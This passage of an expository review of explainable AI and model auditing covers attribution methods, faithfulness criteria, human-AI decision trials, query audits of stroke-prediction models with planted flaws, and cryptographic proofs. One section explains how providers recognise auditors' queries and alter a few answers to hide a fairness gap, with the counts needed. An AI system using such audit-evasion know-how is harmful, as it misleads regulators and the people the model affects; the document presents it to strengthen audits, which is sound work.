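For questions of this kind, query access is enough and a common form of explanation is unreliable. This supports even the strongest of the three claims about doing without explanation, but only for examiners who know what to ask and try the right combinations of inputs. In the first two-input model, someone who changed one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though the two together determine the output.

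Ulrike von Luxburg gave another argument for the same limit in a 2023 talk, which Jessica Hullman reported on a statistics blog. Researchers have extended Shapley values to give credit to pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs as well as single inputs. The extended values give an exact description of a model once the groups are as large as the largest set of inputs that interact in it. Ordinary SHAP is therefore enough for a model that only adds up separate effects, but people could read such a model without it. In a deep network, the same few numbers average over an enormous number of interactions, so they don't describe the model exactly.

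### Tests on models with known faults

An attribution that is unreliable in theory can still help in practice. To test whether it does, researchers need to know what a model actually bases its predictions on, so they usually train one to rely on something they chose.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) did this with image classifiers that are small by present standards. For one model, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so that the network could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on such a cue, they added it to images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a model contaminated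 if this happened more than 85% of the time and normal if it happened less than 10%.

The researchers then tried four attribution methods, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, and one that ranks training images by their influence. When they knew about the cue and chose images that contained it, the attribution and concept methods could reveal the tag and the stripes but did worse with the blur. Someone who does not know about the cue will often look at images without it, and on those images none of the methods could reliably distinguish a contaminated model from a normal one. The attribution methods also wrongly highlighted the tag for models that did not use it.

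The same paper reports a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They examined a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious cues. Each participant saw either one of three kinds of explanation or only the predictions. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect that the classifier relied on a spurious cue. Only the concept method helped those who had been warned, and only when the cue was visible.

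An examiner who suspects the tag can test it more directly by pasting it onto an X-ray and seeing whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to establish which of their models were contaminated. The explanations they tried were weakest when an examiner had no suspicion to test, which is also when direct queries are hardest to choose.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), replying to another paper from that year, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. Both papers compare explanations of a contaminated model with explanations of a clean one. This is a fair way to measure whether explanations carry a trace of the fault, but an examiner who has only one model has no clean model to compare it with.

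SHAP did better in Delaunay's experiments. They use typed decision models, a new kind of language model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay gave these models short clinical notes with a planted rule, such as an instruction to classify the patient as needing immediate care if the note contained the word "saffron". Attributions should then pick out "saffron". Every method found the trigger when there was only one. With two trigger words, either of which was enough, leave-one-out attribution, which removes one word at a time, identified the triggers with a precision of only 0.64. LIME's precision was 0.74, and it fell to 0.49 with three alternative triggers. Versions of SHAP stayed between 0.97 and 0.99.

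One of Delaunay's invented patients has a drooping face and slurred speech, and the model's probability that he needs immediate care is 0.987. Removing any single word changes that probability by less than 0.01. As in the two-input model, when either of two words is enough, removing one leaves the probability close to 1. Leave-one-out attribution, which tests words one at a time, therefore ranks "glasses" and "insistence" among the five most important words, while one version of SHAP ranks "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest.

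SHAP still could not tell whether the model needed one trigger word or both, since the credit is the same. Four queries can. For two words a and b, one computes

v({a,b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅)

which is −1 if either word is enough and +1 if the model needs both. In Delaunay's tests the sign was right in 98 to 100% of cases.

The missing information helped some observers predict the model. Delaunay asked four other AI models to guess one decision model's outputs on 55 notes. With plain attributions, they were almost always wrong when a note contained only one of two words that were both necessary. When the explanation also gave the signs of the interactions, one observer's accuracy rose from 80% with no explanation to 98%, and another's rose from 75% to as much as 96%. The other two gained at most two percentage points. The test included no human observers and only one small decision model.

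### Disagreement about what makes an explanation faithful

When researchers plant a rule, they know what a correct explanation should show, but they lack this knowledge for real models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a test that doesn't require it. If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For each input, they draw a curve showing how far each value pushes the prediction up or down. To predict a new case, they take the reading from each input's curve and add the readings up. The only further fitting sets the overall level of the predictions.

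They applied the test to SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce such curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one input varies. Accumulated local effects are similar, but use only small changes around values that occur in the data. The table gives averages over four types of black box. The first column is the share of variation in the black box's output that the rebuilt predictor reproduces, over 13 real datasets. The second column scores predictions against true outcomes on the classification tasks, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning a perfect ranking of cases.

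| Predictor | Match with the black box (R²) | Ranking of true outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |
| Readable additive model fitted to the data | not reported | 0.900 |
| Black box | 1 | 0.917 |

The explanations clearly contain information. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, the match with the black box fell below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. LIME scored low partly because its penalty shrinks the weights, and rescaling its curves raised the match to 0.762. SHAP's lead depends on the data. When the inputs were statistically independent, partial dependence did slightly better, as a theorem in the paper predicts.

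The curves leave out interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Take the two-input model where either input is enough to make the output 1, and suppose each input is 1 half the time, independently of the other. The best possible sum of separate effects then reproduces two thirds of the variation in the output. If the output is instead 1 only when the inputs differ, the best sum reproduces none of the variation, because neither input has any effect on average.

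Selbæk and Hammer think their results weigh somewhat against Rudin's advice to prefer readable models. The black box scores 0.917 and the readable additive model 0.900, and the black box's SHAP curves convey nearly as much about the task as the readable model does. But the advantage of 0.017 comes from interactions, which the curves omit. A hospital that keeps the black box and attaches SHAP curves therefore gets the extra accuracy without an explanation of where it comes from. The curves describe the rest of the model only approximately, whereas the readable model would have given the hospital an exact description. If the extra 0.017 is worth having, the reason to choose the black box is its tested performance, and the curves add little to that reason.

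Researchers have also proposed many numerical scores for an explanation's quality. Selbæk and Hammer tested five of them by damaging explanations and checking whether each score rated the intact version better. Two scores did so about 96% and 98% of the time. A third, infidelity, worked when the damage was added noise, but rated the intact explanation better than a shuffled one in only 35% of comparisons. The other two, which reward explanations for concentrating on few inputs, usually rated the damaged version better, since noise sometimes makes an explanation look more concentrated.

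Even sound scores can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines two common criteria for explanations that name a set of important inputs. An explanation does well on sufficiency if the prediction holds when the model keeps only the named inputs, and on comprehensiveness if the prediction no longer holds when those inputs are removed. For the model in which either input is enough, the explanation "because of the first input" is perfectly sufficient, since the first input alone keeps the output at 1. It fails on comprehensiveness, because the second input still keeps the output at 1 when the first is removed. For the model that needs both inputs, the same explanation fails on sufficiency and does well on comprehensiveness.

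Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the measures sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to unspecified claims rather than poor measurement. On their account, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of inputs is not a definite claim until someone specifies what it means. "These inputs were enough" and "the prediction would have failed without these inputs" are different claims, and which one matters depends on the use. A lender's notice to a refused applicant, for example, needs a claim that fits the notice's purpose.

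The demand for a "faithful explanation" seems weaker than it sounds, because a vendor could choose whichever criterion for faithfulness its explanations pass. But once an explanation makes a definite claim about particular inputs, an examiner who can query the model can often check the claim directly by keeping or removing those inputs.

### Reasons that language models write

Language models can explain themselves in fluent prose, which is easier to read than a list of attributions but harder to assess. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such explanations highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They doubt the faithfulness because a model produces its reasons by the same process as its answers, without a separate record of how it reached those answers. Asking a model for reasons can also change its answer. In the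 studies they review, people often found the reasons persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

Removing words from the prompt is a poor test of the reasons a language model gives, because its answer may change over a missing comma or may come from its training rather than the prompt. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating the reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate. In medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

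They also insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is hard to reconcile with their own suggestion. If an explanation states that a patient's potassium is high and that one of her drugs can cause this, the doctor can check both facts. Their truth doesn't depend on whether they played any part in the model's computation. Faithfulness would matter if the doctor used the explanation to judge the model itself, for example to decide whether to trust it with the next patient.

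### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Many experiments have tested whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Measuring the effect of the explanation requires comparing people who see a prediction with an explanation to people who see the same prediction without one. If the comparison group had no AI at all, the measured effect would also include the effect of the prediction.

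In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues compared AI explanations with the right baseline, the AI's answer and confidence alone. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They had help from an AI system about as accurate as they were, so each could catch the other's mistakes. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations produced no further gain over showing the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

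The largest review of such work, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found similar results. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference to these results. That finding comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence about explanations than a trial like Bansal's.

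*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI system has to decide whether there is a route through a maze. If it answers only "yes", a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall, which is much faster than finding a route herself.

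Explanations that let users check an AI system's answers can make even an inaccurate system useful. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who sorts images correctly 80% of the time, and an AI system that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery accepts the correct answers and sorts the other images herself, so her accuracy becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Researchers call this complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI system together are more accurate than either alone.

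Most explanations in the experiments do not let people verify the model's prediction. An attribution can highlight the phrases that led a model to call a film review positive. Even if those phrases are positive, the critic may have hated the film, and the reader has to read the whole review to find out. She also has to read it if the highlighted words look irrelevant, because the label may still be correct. In tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, users cannot verify the prediction when they make the decision, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

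Fok and Weld list 29 experimental comparisons. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's prediction, and the human-AI team did not outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. In three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, the team outperformed both without verifiable explanations, but predictions and confidence scores alone had achieved the same. In the remaining five, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanations did permit verification and the team outperformed both.

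The pattern is striking but tentative, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations permit verification after the results were known, and there were only five successes. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. In several experiments, explanations made people more accurate than they were with the AI's advice alone, but still less accurate than the AI. Fok and Weld suspect that the explanations simply persuaded people to defer to a system more accurate than they were. A hospital might still welcome that improvement, though it could achieve it more simply by using the model's predictions directly.

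The theory also fits the study in which radiologists found more lung lesions when a system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. A radiologist can look at a highlighted patch and judge whether it contains a lesion. But the doctor on the ward couldn't verify the 12% risk for one patient from any account of how the model computed it. An attribution to breathing rate might still prompt her to count the woman's breaths again and find a recording error.

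If Fok and Weld are right, the cases in which explanations help are weak evidence against the modest claim that people can act on predictions without an account of the model. The line through the maze is evidence about the maze, and would be just as useful if the system had found the answer by some other method and drawn the route afterwards. Fok and Weld accept this, and say that for a single decision faithfulness matters less than verifiability. In these cases people need something they can check, and it doesn't have to describe the model.

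Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, blames the way systems present their advice, because giving an answer and then defending it fixes people's attention on that answer. Miller cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which explanations failed to stop people following wrong advice and sometimes made them more likely to follow it. Forcing people to think first, for instance by making them decide before they saw the recommendation, reduced the problem slightly, but it didn't significantly improve overall performance and participants liked it least. The results are mostly disappointing, though Miller also cites a few experiments in which explanations did better.

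Miller would have the system stop making recommendations. Instead, the doctor would propose a diagnosis, and the system would list the evidence for and against that diagnosis and any alternative she wanted to consider. This would suit decisions that are important, infrequent and not too urgent. The system would still give explanations, but they would be about the patient rather than the model. Miller bases this proposal on research into how experts reason. It would need the same kind of trial that the older explanations have mostly failed.

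### Explanations for debugging and discovery

Some researchers think these trials test the wrong users. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, distinguish explanations that help customers and patients accept a decision from explanations that help developers question a model. A developer looking for faults can cope with complicated output and use several methods at once, each of which reveals something different. Biecek and Samek object to reviewers who demand trials with ordinary users before accepting a new method, since those users may never see it. Fok and Weld limit their theory to individual decisions, and agree that explanations may be more useful for debugging, audits and discovery.

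The best-known favourable result comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed its predictions for ten photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 suggested it might be using the snow. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

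Different conditions may explain why this result seems to conflict with the failures that Adebayo and colleagues found. The students could see the snow in the photographs, and Adebayo and colleagues also found that attributions could reveal a visible cue in images that contained it. A developer who explains many varied cases therefore has some chance of finding an unexpected fault, and a better chance if the fault is visible and common, but she can't be sure that she has found every fault. The students' task also included no alternative method, such as a systematic search for groups of photographs on which the model did badly.

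Scientists can also use explanations to learn about the world, because they can test what a model suggests. For *Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning* (2023), Wong and colleagues measured the effects of 39,312 compounds on bacteria and human cells, trained neural networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million more. A search algorithm then identified the parts of each promising molecule that accounted for its high score. The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that the active ones were concentrated in the structural classes identified by these explanations. Compounds from one class worked against drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* and reduced infections in mice. The explanations helped the chemists choose which structures to test, but the evidence that the compounds worked came from the experiments.

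## Auditing a model through records and queries

Explanation methods can miss faults that an auditor has not thought of, and many only summarise queries she could run herself. She can also work directly from records of the model's past predictions and from its outputs for inputs she chooses.

### What a system has to record

Suppose a patient died overnight and no alert went out. An investigator wants to know whether the model underestimated his risk or somebody had raised the alert threshold. She needs the inputs as the model received them, the model version, the output, and the threshold in force that night. If the output was 11% and the threshold was 15% instead of the usual 10%, the usual threshold would have triggered an alert, and she should ask who changed the setting.

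Chandrasekaran describes such a record for a model that outputs yes, no or "TBD", which refers the case to a person. For each prediction, the system stores identifiers for the input and the model, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final decision. Chandrasekaran lists several properties that make a system auditable. Traceability means a reviewer can identify the model version, data and thresholds behind a result. Replayability means she can rerun an evaluation from the stored commands, outputs, labels and settings. Threshold reconstructability means she can work out the rule that turned probabilities into decisions, including what happened when no probability was high enough.

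To rerun a single case, the hospital must keep the input itself, not just an identifier for it, because staff may have corrected the patient's record since the model ran. The hospital must also keep a copy of any program that filled in missing laboratory values beforehand, in the version used, and the seed for any random numbers the model used.

These details matter in Chandrasekaran's own evaluation, which reports two calibration errors, 0.0338 and 0.0413, for the same model on the same validation cases, apparently because two programs grouped the predictions differently. The final data files also have no column for each example's source, so Chandrasekaran could not give an exact breakdown by source.

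A system with good records is auditable, but it may be neither transparent nor explainable. Verma and colleagues define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and use. Explainability means making those processes understandable to people. A company that publishes a neural network's weights and training data is transparent, even if nobody understands how the network reaches its outputs. A nurse can fully explain a NEWS2 score, but nobody can audit last month's scores if the ward throws away its charts.

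The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, and some of these systems also need an assessment by an independent "notified body". Verma and colleagues observe that explainability is one of the Act's principles, but that the Act contains no specific rules or techniques for achieving it in an audit. They add that companies rarely publish the results of their internal audits, which is partly why outsiders don't find those audits credible.

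### How a query audit works

Records cover only cases that have already occurred. An auditor who can query the model can test other cases, but first needs a claim specific enough to check. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) derived requirements for audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. They write that an audit must specify which system it covers, what behaviour it examines, under what conditions, and what result would be acceptable.

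"The lender's model is fair" does not meet this standard. "Among applicants like last year's, the model's approval rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points" does. If h(X) = 1 means that the model approves application X, the gap is

d = P(h(X) = 1 | man) − P(h(X) = 1 | woman).

The auditor should next draw applications at random from people like the lender's customers, because the gap in approval rates between men and women might be quite different among applicants she invented. She then runs the model on the sampled applications and compares the two rates. If it approves 520 of 1,000 men and 490 of 1,000 women, the gap is three percentage points.

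Another sample would have given a slightly different gap, so the result needs an error margin. For groups of n₁ and n₀ people with approval rates p₁ and p₀, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ].

With 1,000 people in each group and rates near 50%, this is 1.96 × √(0.00025 + 0.00025), or about 4.4 percentage points either way. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in favour of women to 7.4 points in favour of men, so the auditor cannot conclude that the model meets the five-point limit, even though the gap she measured is well within it. If she passed every model with a measured gap of five points or less, she would pass a model with a true gap of seven points nearly one time in five.

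Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a margin of one percentage point would take about 19,200 in each group. The margin depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the 2,000 applicants included only 100 women, the margin would be about ten points.

The gap between groups does not show whether the model uses an applicant's sex directly. To test that, the auditor can run each application twice, changing only the recorded sex. If none of 1,000 decisions changes, she can be 95% confident that the switch would alter fewer than about 0.3% of decisions for similar applicants. The model could still favour men through other inputs, such as occupation, and only the comparison of approval rates would reveal that effect. Repeating decisions in this way is much harder when auditing human recruiters, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists the ease of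 repeated queries among the reasons AI systems suit this kind of audit.

### A blinded audit of models with planted flaws

The lender's auditor knew which property to check, but an auditor who does not know what might be wrong has to decide what to try. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could decide what to try when it could only query the models it was auditing.

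The researchers used public data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Their models used 25 facts recorded when each patient joined the trial. Some predicted death within six months, and the others predicted death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network, gradient-boosted trees, and an explainable boosting machine, which is a readable model that adds up the effects of individual inputs and a few interactions between them. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, for a total of 32.

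The flaws changed a prediction's log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability. One copy subtracted 1 from the log-odds for a subgroup, such as women with hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field. This lowers a 12% risk to about 5%. The subgroups made up 6% to 13% of the training patients. Another copy reversed the effect of an established risk factor, such as drowsiness, so that it lowered the predicted risk by as much as it had raised it. The third copy added 1 to or subtracted 1 from the log-odds for patients above an arbitrary cut-off for age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

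GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times in independent sessions. Its only tool ran calculations and returned the model's predictions for any inputs GPT-6 Astra chose. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging before any audit began, and a program applied them. The prompt did not mention that anyone had planted flaws, but it listed three kinds of problem to look for: a subgroup with the wrong risk, an effect in the wrong direction, or an abrupt step. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

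| Planted flaw | Audits in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which a purpose-written script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Risk factor reversed | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 flawed models rather than 72 independent attempts. The success rate was 96%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%. All three misses were on one logistic regression, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (difficulty judging where things are). This reversal was the smallest in the experiment.

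GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the audited model's average behaviour, and 60% of them failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. They later found that most of the 655 failed reports described real behaviour. In 412, the model did behave as reported, but the effect was below the check's minimum size of 0.25 in log-odds. Nearly all of these effects were small steps in the two kinds of model whose predictions naturally move in steps. A typical one would change a 12% risk to about 14%. Another 79 reports described behaviour that held for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described behaviour that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

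GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. This makes the long lists easier to use, but only for someone who already knows that the model has a serious flaw. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unflawed models, and the first problem listed passed the check in only six of those. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program check each one with further queries before a person reads it.

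The comparison with the script is uneven, because the script was written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw, included a list of risk factors whose effects are well established, and used almost the same measurements as the check. Its result is good evidence that queries are enough to find large faults of a known kind. GPT-6 Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself, but it was also told what kinds of problem to look for. Neither result shows how often an auditor would find a kind of fault that nobody had described to it. The flaws were also artificial and mostly large, and Liu and Yang tested only one language model on one well-known dataset.

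The audits were much less useful as a source of medical knowledge, since an accurate description of a model includes any noise the model has learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that doctors would not expect, and 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A simple statistical search of the training data produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. After Liu and Yang removed candidates that failed a check on the training data, the rates were about the same, 33% for the language model and 30% for the search.

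### Whether the auditor's own formula is an explanation

In each audit, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula as a surrogate for the model. On average, these formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a simpler formula that Liu and Yang fitted. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were least accurate for the neural networks, with an average error of 0.27 in log-odds. For a patient whose risk is 12%, an error of that size would give about 9% or 15%, and the lower figure would not trigger the ward's alert.

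The typical formula had 128 terms, about 25 of which multiplied two inputs together, so it is borderline human-readable. A doctor can read any one term, such as a fixed increase in risk for each year of age over 70, but could not hold the whole formula in mind. Liu and Yang point out that such a formula can be tested, but that no clinician could take it in quickly. A program can use it easily, which makes it closer to a second model than to an explanation for the doctor.

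The experiment cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra needed a readable account of the model to find the flaws, because it was prompted to give an explanation and a surrogate in every audit. The script is better evidence, because it found every flaw without one. It fitted simple formulas as part of its measurements, but nobody had to read them. This supports the claim that auditors can do without a readable account of the model, at least for faults of a known kind. Writing the script did require knowing whether each risk factor should raise or lower the risk of stroke, but that is medical knowledge rather than knowledge of the model.

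The modest claim is that an auditor can find a fault without first having an explanation of the model, and here the finding came from queries. A finding such as "the model underestimates the risk for women with hemianopia" is itself a readable account of how the model behaves, so in that sense every successful audit ends with a small explanation.

### Providers that treat auditors differently

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also claims that the results of query audits are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That is true only if customers get the same outputs as the auditor. A provider that recognises the auditor's queries can change its answers to them without changing the model.

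*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case that did not involve a prediction model. Meta's Ad Library lets regulators and researchers search for advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters investigation, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what it found. As a result, the regulators' searches made the platform appear to have fewer scam advertisements than it did.

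Godinot and colleagues calculate how few answers a provider would have to change. Changing one decision in a group of n people moves that group's approval rate by 1/n. To reduce a gap from d to the permitted ε, the provider must therefore change at least

(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. In an audit with 200 people in each group, two changed answers can hide one percentage point. An honest audit of that size would have a margin of nearly ten points, so it could not reliably detect such a small excess anyway. But hiding ten points would take only 20 changed answers out of 400.

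An auditor can include check queries, for which she already knows the model's output because she or someone else has obtained it as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers and cannot recognise any of the k check queries, the chance that it changes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ.

If the provider changed 20 of 2,000 answers, 50 check queries would expose it about 39% of the time. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes that the auditor instead decide in advance which sets of answers a plausible model could give, and treat very unlikely sets as a sign of manipulation. This works only if the auditor's expectations are right. Otherwise, an honest provider with an unusual model would look dishonest.

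Godinot and colleagues also propose hiding the auditor's questions from the provider. The provider first runs its model on a large set of cases and commits to all the answers. The auditor then reads a random subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that prevents the provider from learning which answers she has read. The provider therefore can't alter only the answers she will read, and would have to alter many more to mislead her.

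They calculated that a provider trying to hide half of its model's racial gap on COMPAS defendant data would have to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 in the new one. With 50 check queries, the chance of detection rises from 68% in the ordinary audit to 90% in the new one. On a hate-speech dataset, it rises only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because the gap between groups is tiny and the smaller group makes up 8% of the cases. The provider also knows the full set of cases, so it could behave well on those and differently on everything else.

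### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Cryptography can help check that customers get the same model that was audited. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance company that wants to keep its model secret. The company publishes a commitment, a string computed from the model's weights and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the company cannot later find different weights that match it. If the company switches models after the audit, it can no longer prove that its answers come from the model it committed to.

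The commitment alone does not reveal a switch, so somebody still has to ask for that proof. The company can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces another party that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could prove that the committed model outputs "refuse" for this customer's claim. The customer's computer can check the proof without receiving the weights.

Proving every answer can be slow. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) estimates about nine minutes per answer for a fairly large image network, even with a highly optimised system, and proposes leaving most of the checking until later. The provider first commits to a model and proves that its approval rates for two groups on a test dataset differ by no more than a set limit. Each customer then receives a signed answer and sends the auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the query and answer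 that does not reveal either. Later the provider proves that the recorded decisions for real customers also meet the limit. For a random sample of ν customers from each group, it must also prove that the committed model produced the recorded answer and that the record matches the fingerprint.

If cheating has changed the measured gap by ε, the chance of catching it is at least

1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν.

With 3,800 customers from each group, a provider that hides one percentage point has at most about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. For a quarter of a point, the chance is at most about 0.9%. Customers wait about a quarter of a second for an answer. The later audit took about 83 minutes on a laptop for a logistic regression. For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate just under ten seconds per audited query. The guarantee assumes that the provider,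 auditor and customers do not collude, that customers submit true information, and that nobody creates fake customers.

Other systems prove a property of a model from its weights instead of checking individual answers. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures fairness using a model's weights and some aggregate information about its inputs, without a specific dataset. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

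*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) proves local robustness, meaning that no sufficiently small change to a given input would change the predicted class. A hospital might want this assurance if recorded vital signs often contain slight errors. A finite number of queries cannot establish it in general, because there are infinitely many small changes. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, the proof took about four to six minutes to produce and 10 to 14 seconds to check. When the weights are public, the same analysis takes less than half a second. The prototype used versions of the cryptographic components that do not provide secrecy, though Zhong and colleagues expect the secret versions to be slower by only a small constant factor.

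The guarantee applies to a version of the network with rounded numbers, not to the original, and the provider has to disclose the network's architecture. The method can also fail to prove that a robust model is robust, so the absence of a proof is not evidence of a fault.

These proofs establish only what the parties agreed to prove. As Luck and colleagues point out, a property that holds on an audit dataset known to the provider may not hold on fresh data, so the test data must be independent of the model and its training. A lender could also prove that it approves men and women at equal rates and still refuse people who would have repaid their loans.

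Still, the proofs let an audit use a model's internals without disclosing them to the auditor. The provider's program uses the weights and the auditor learns whether the statement is true, but neither the provider nor the auditor needs an explanation of the model. Franzese and colleagues describe this as giving the auditor something like white-box access for a fixed list of operations.

### When query access is too little

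Auditors' access can fall at several levels between queries alone and complete disclosure. *Access Denied* (2025) describes grey-box access, in which auditors can examine some but not all of a model's inner workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every audit should have at least query access, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. Query access also lets auditors reuse a test after the developer changes the model's architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form.

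Casper and colleagues argue that this minimum is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with access to the weights and gradients can search more effectively for inputs that make a model misbehave. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) and see what behaviour emerges. She can use documents, code and the developer's own test results to work out which faults to look for.

Liu and Yang's results are only weak evidence against this. When they gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks, its surrogates reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% when it could only query them. But neither network had a flaw, so the comparison does not show whether the weights would have helped it find one. The networks were also tiny, with at most two hidden layers of 32 units. A general-purpose language model accepts far more possible inputs,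 and an auditor can try only a very small fraction of them.

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's weights, and most of the uses they have in mind do not require anyone to understand the model's computation. A program can follow gradients towards a harmful output, and an auditor can observe how a fine-tuned model behaves. Casper and colleagues also value the chance to interpret the model more thoroughly, but their argument for access to the weights would hold without it.

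Some audits examine how a model was made. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes two ways a developer could manipulate a model. In one, hard manipulation, the developer edits the parameters by hand after training. Queries might reveal the effects of the edit, but they cannot show that anyone made it. An auditor who has the training data and code can find the edit in the code. This assumes that developers would describe their work vaguely but would not risk the penalties for falsifying documents.

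In soft manipulation, the developer trains many models that perform about equally well and picks the one that suits its interests. An auditor who repeats the training with the same data and code gets the same model and finds nothing wrong, because nobody has edited anything. Even with complete access to the chosen model, the auditor could not tell how the developer chose it without a record of all the models the developer trained and compared.

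## Testing predictions against outcomes, rules and proofs

An audit can establish what a model outputs, but not whether the output is right. The hospital's model will return 12% for the woman's record however often an auditor queries it, and whatever happens to her afterwards. A tester needs something to compare the prediction with, usually the outcome. If the outcome comes late or never, the tester may still be able to check the prediction against a rule that correct predictions must obey, or check a proof supplied with the answer.

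### Forecasts scored on every storm

Comparing probabilities with outcomes requires a score, and a badly chosen score rewards false predictions. Suppose the woman's true risk is 12%. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if she deteriorates and 0 if she does not. If the score is the distance between p and y, where lower is better, a model that outputs 12% scores 0.21 on average for patients like her. A model that outputs 0% gets a better average score, 0.12, even though the risk is real.

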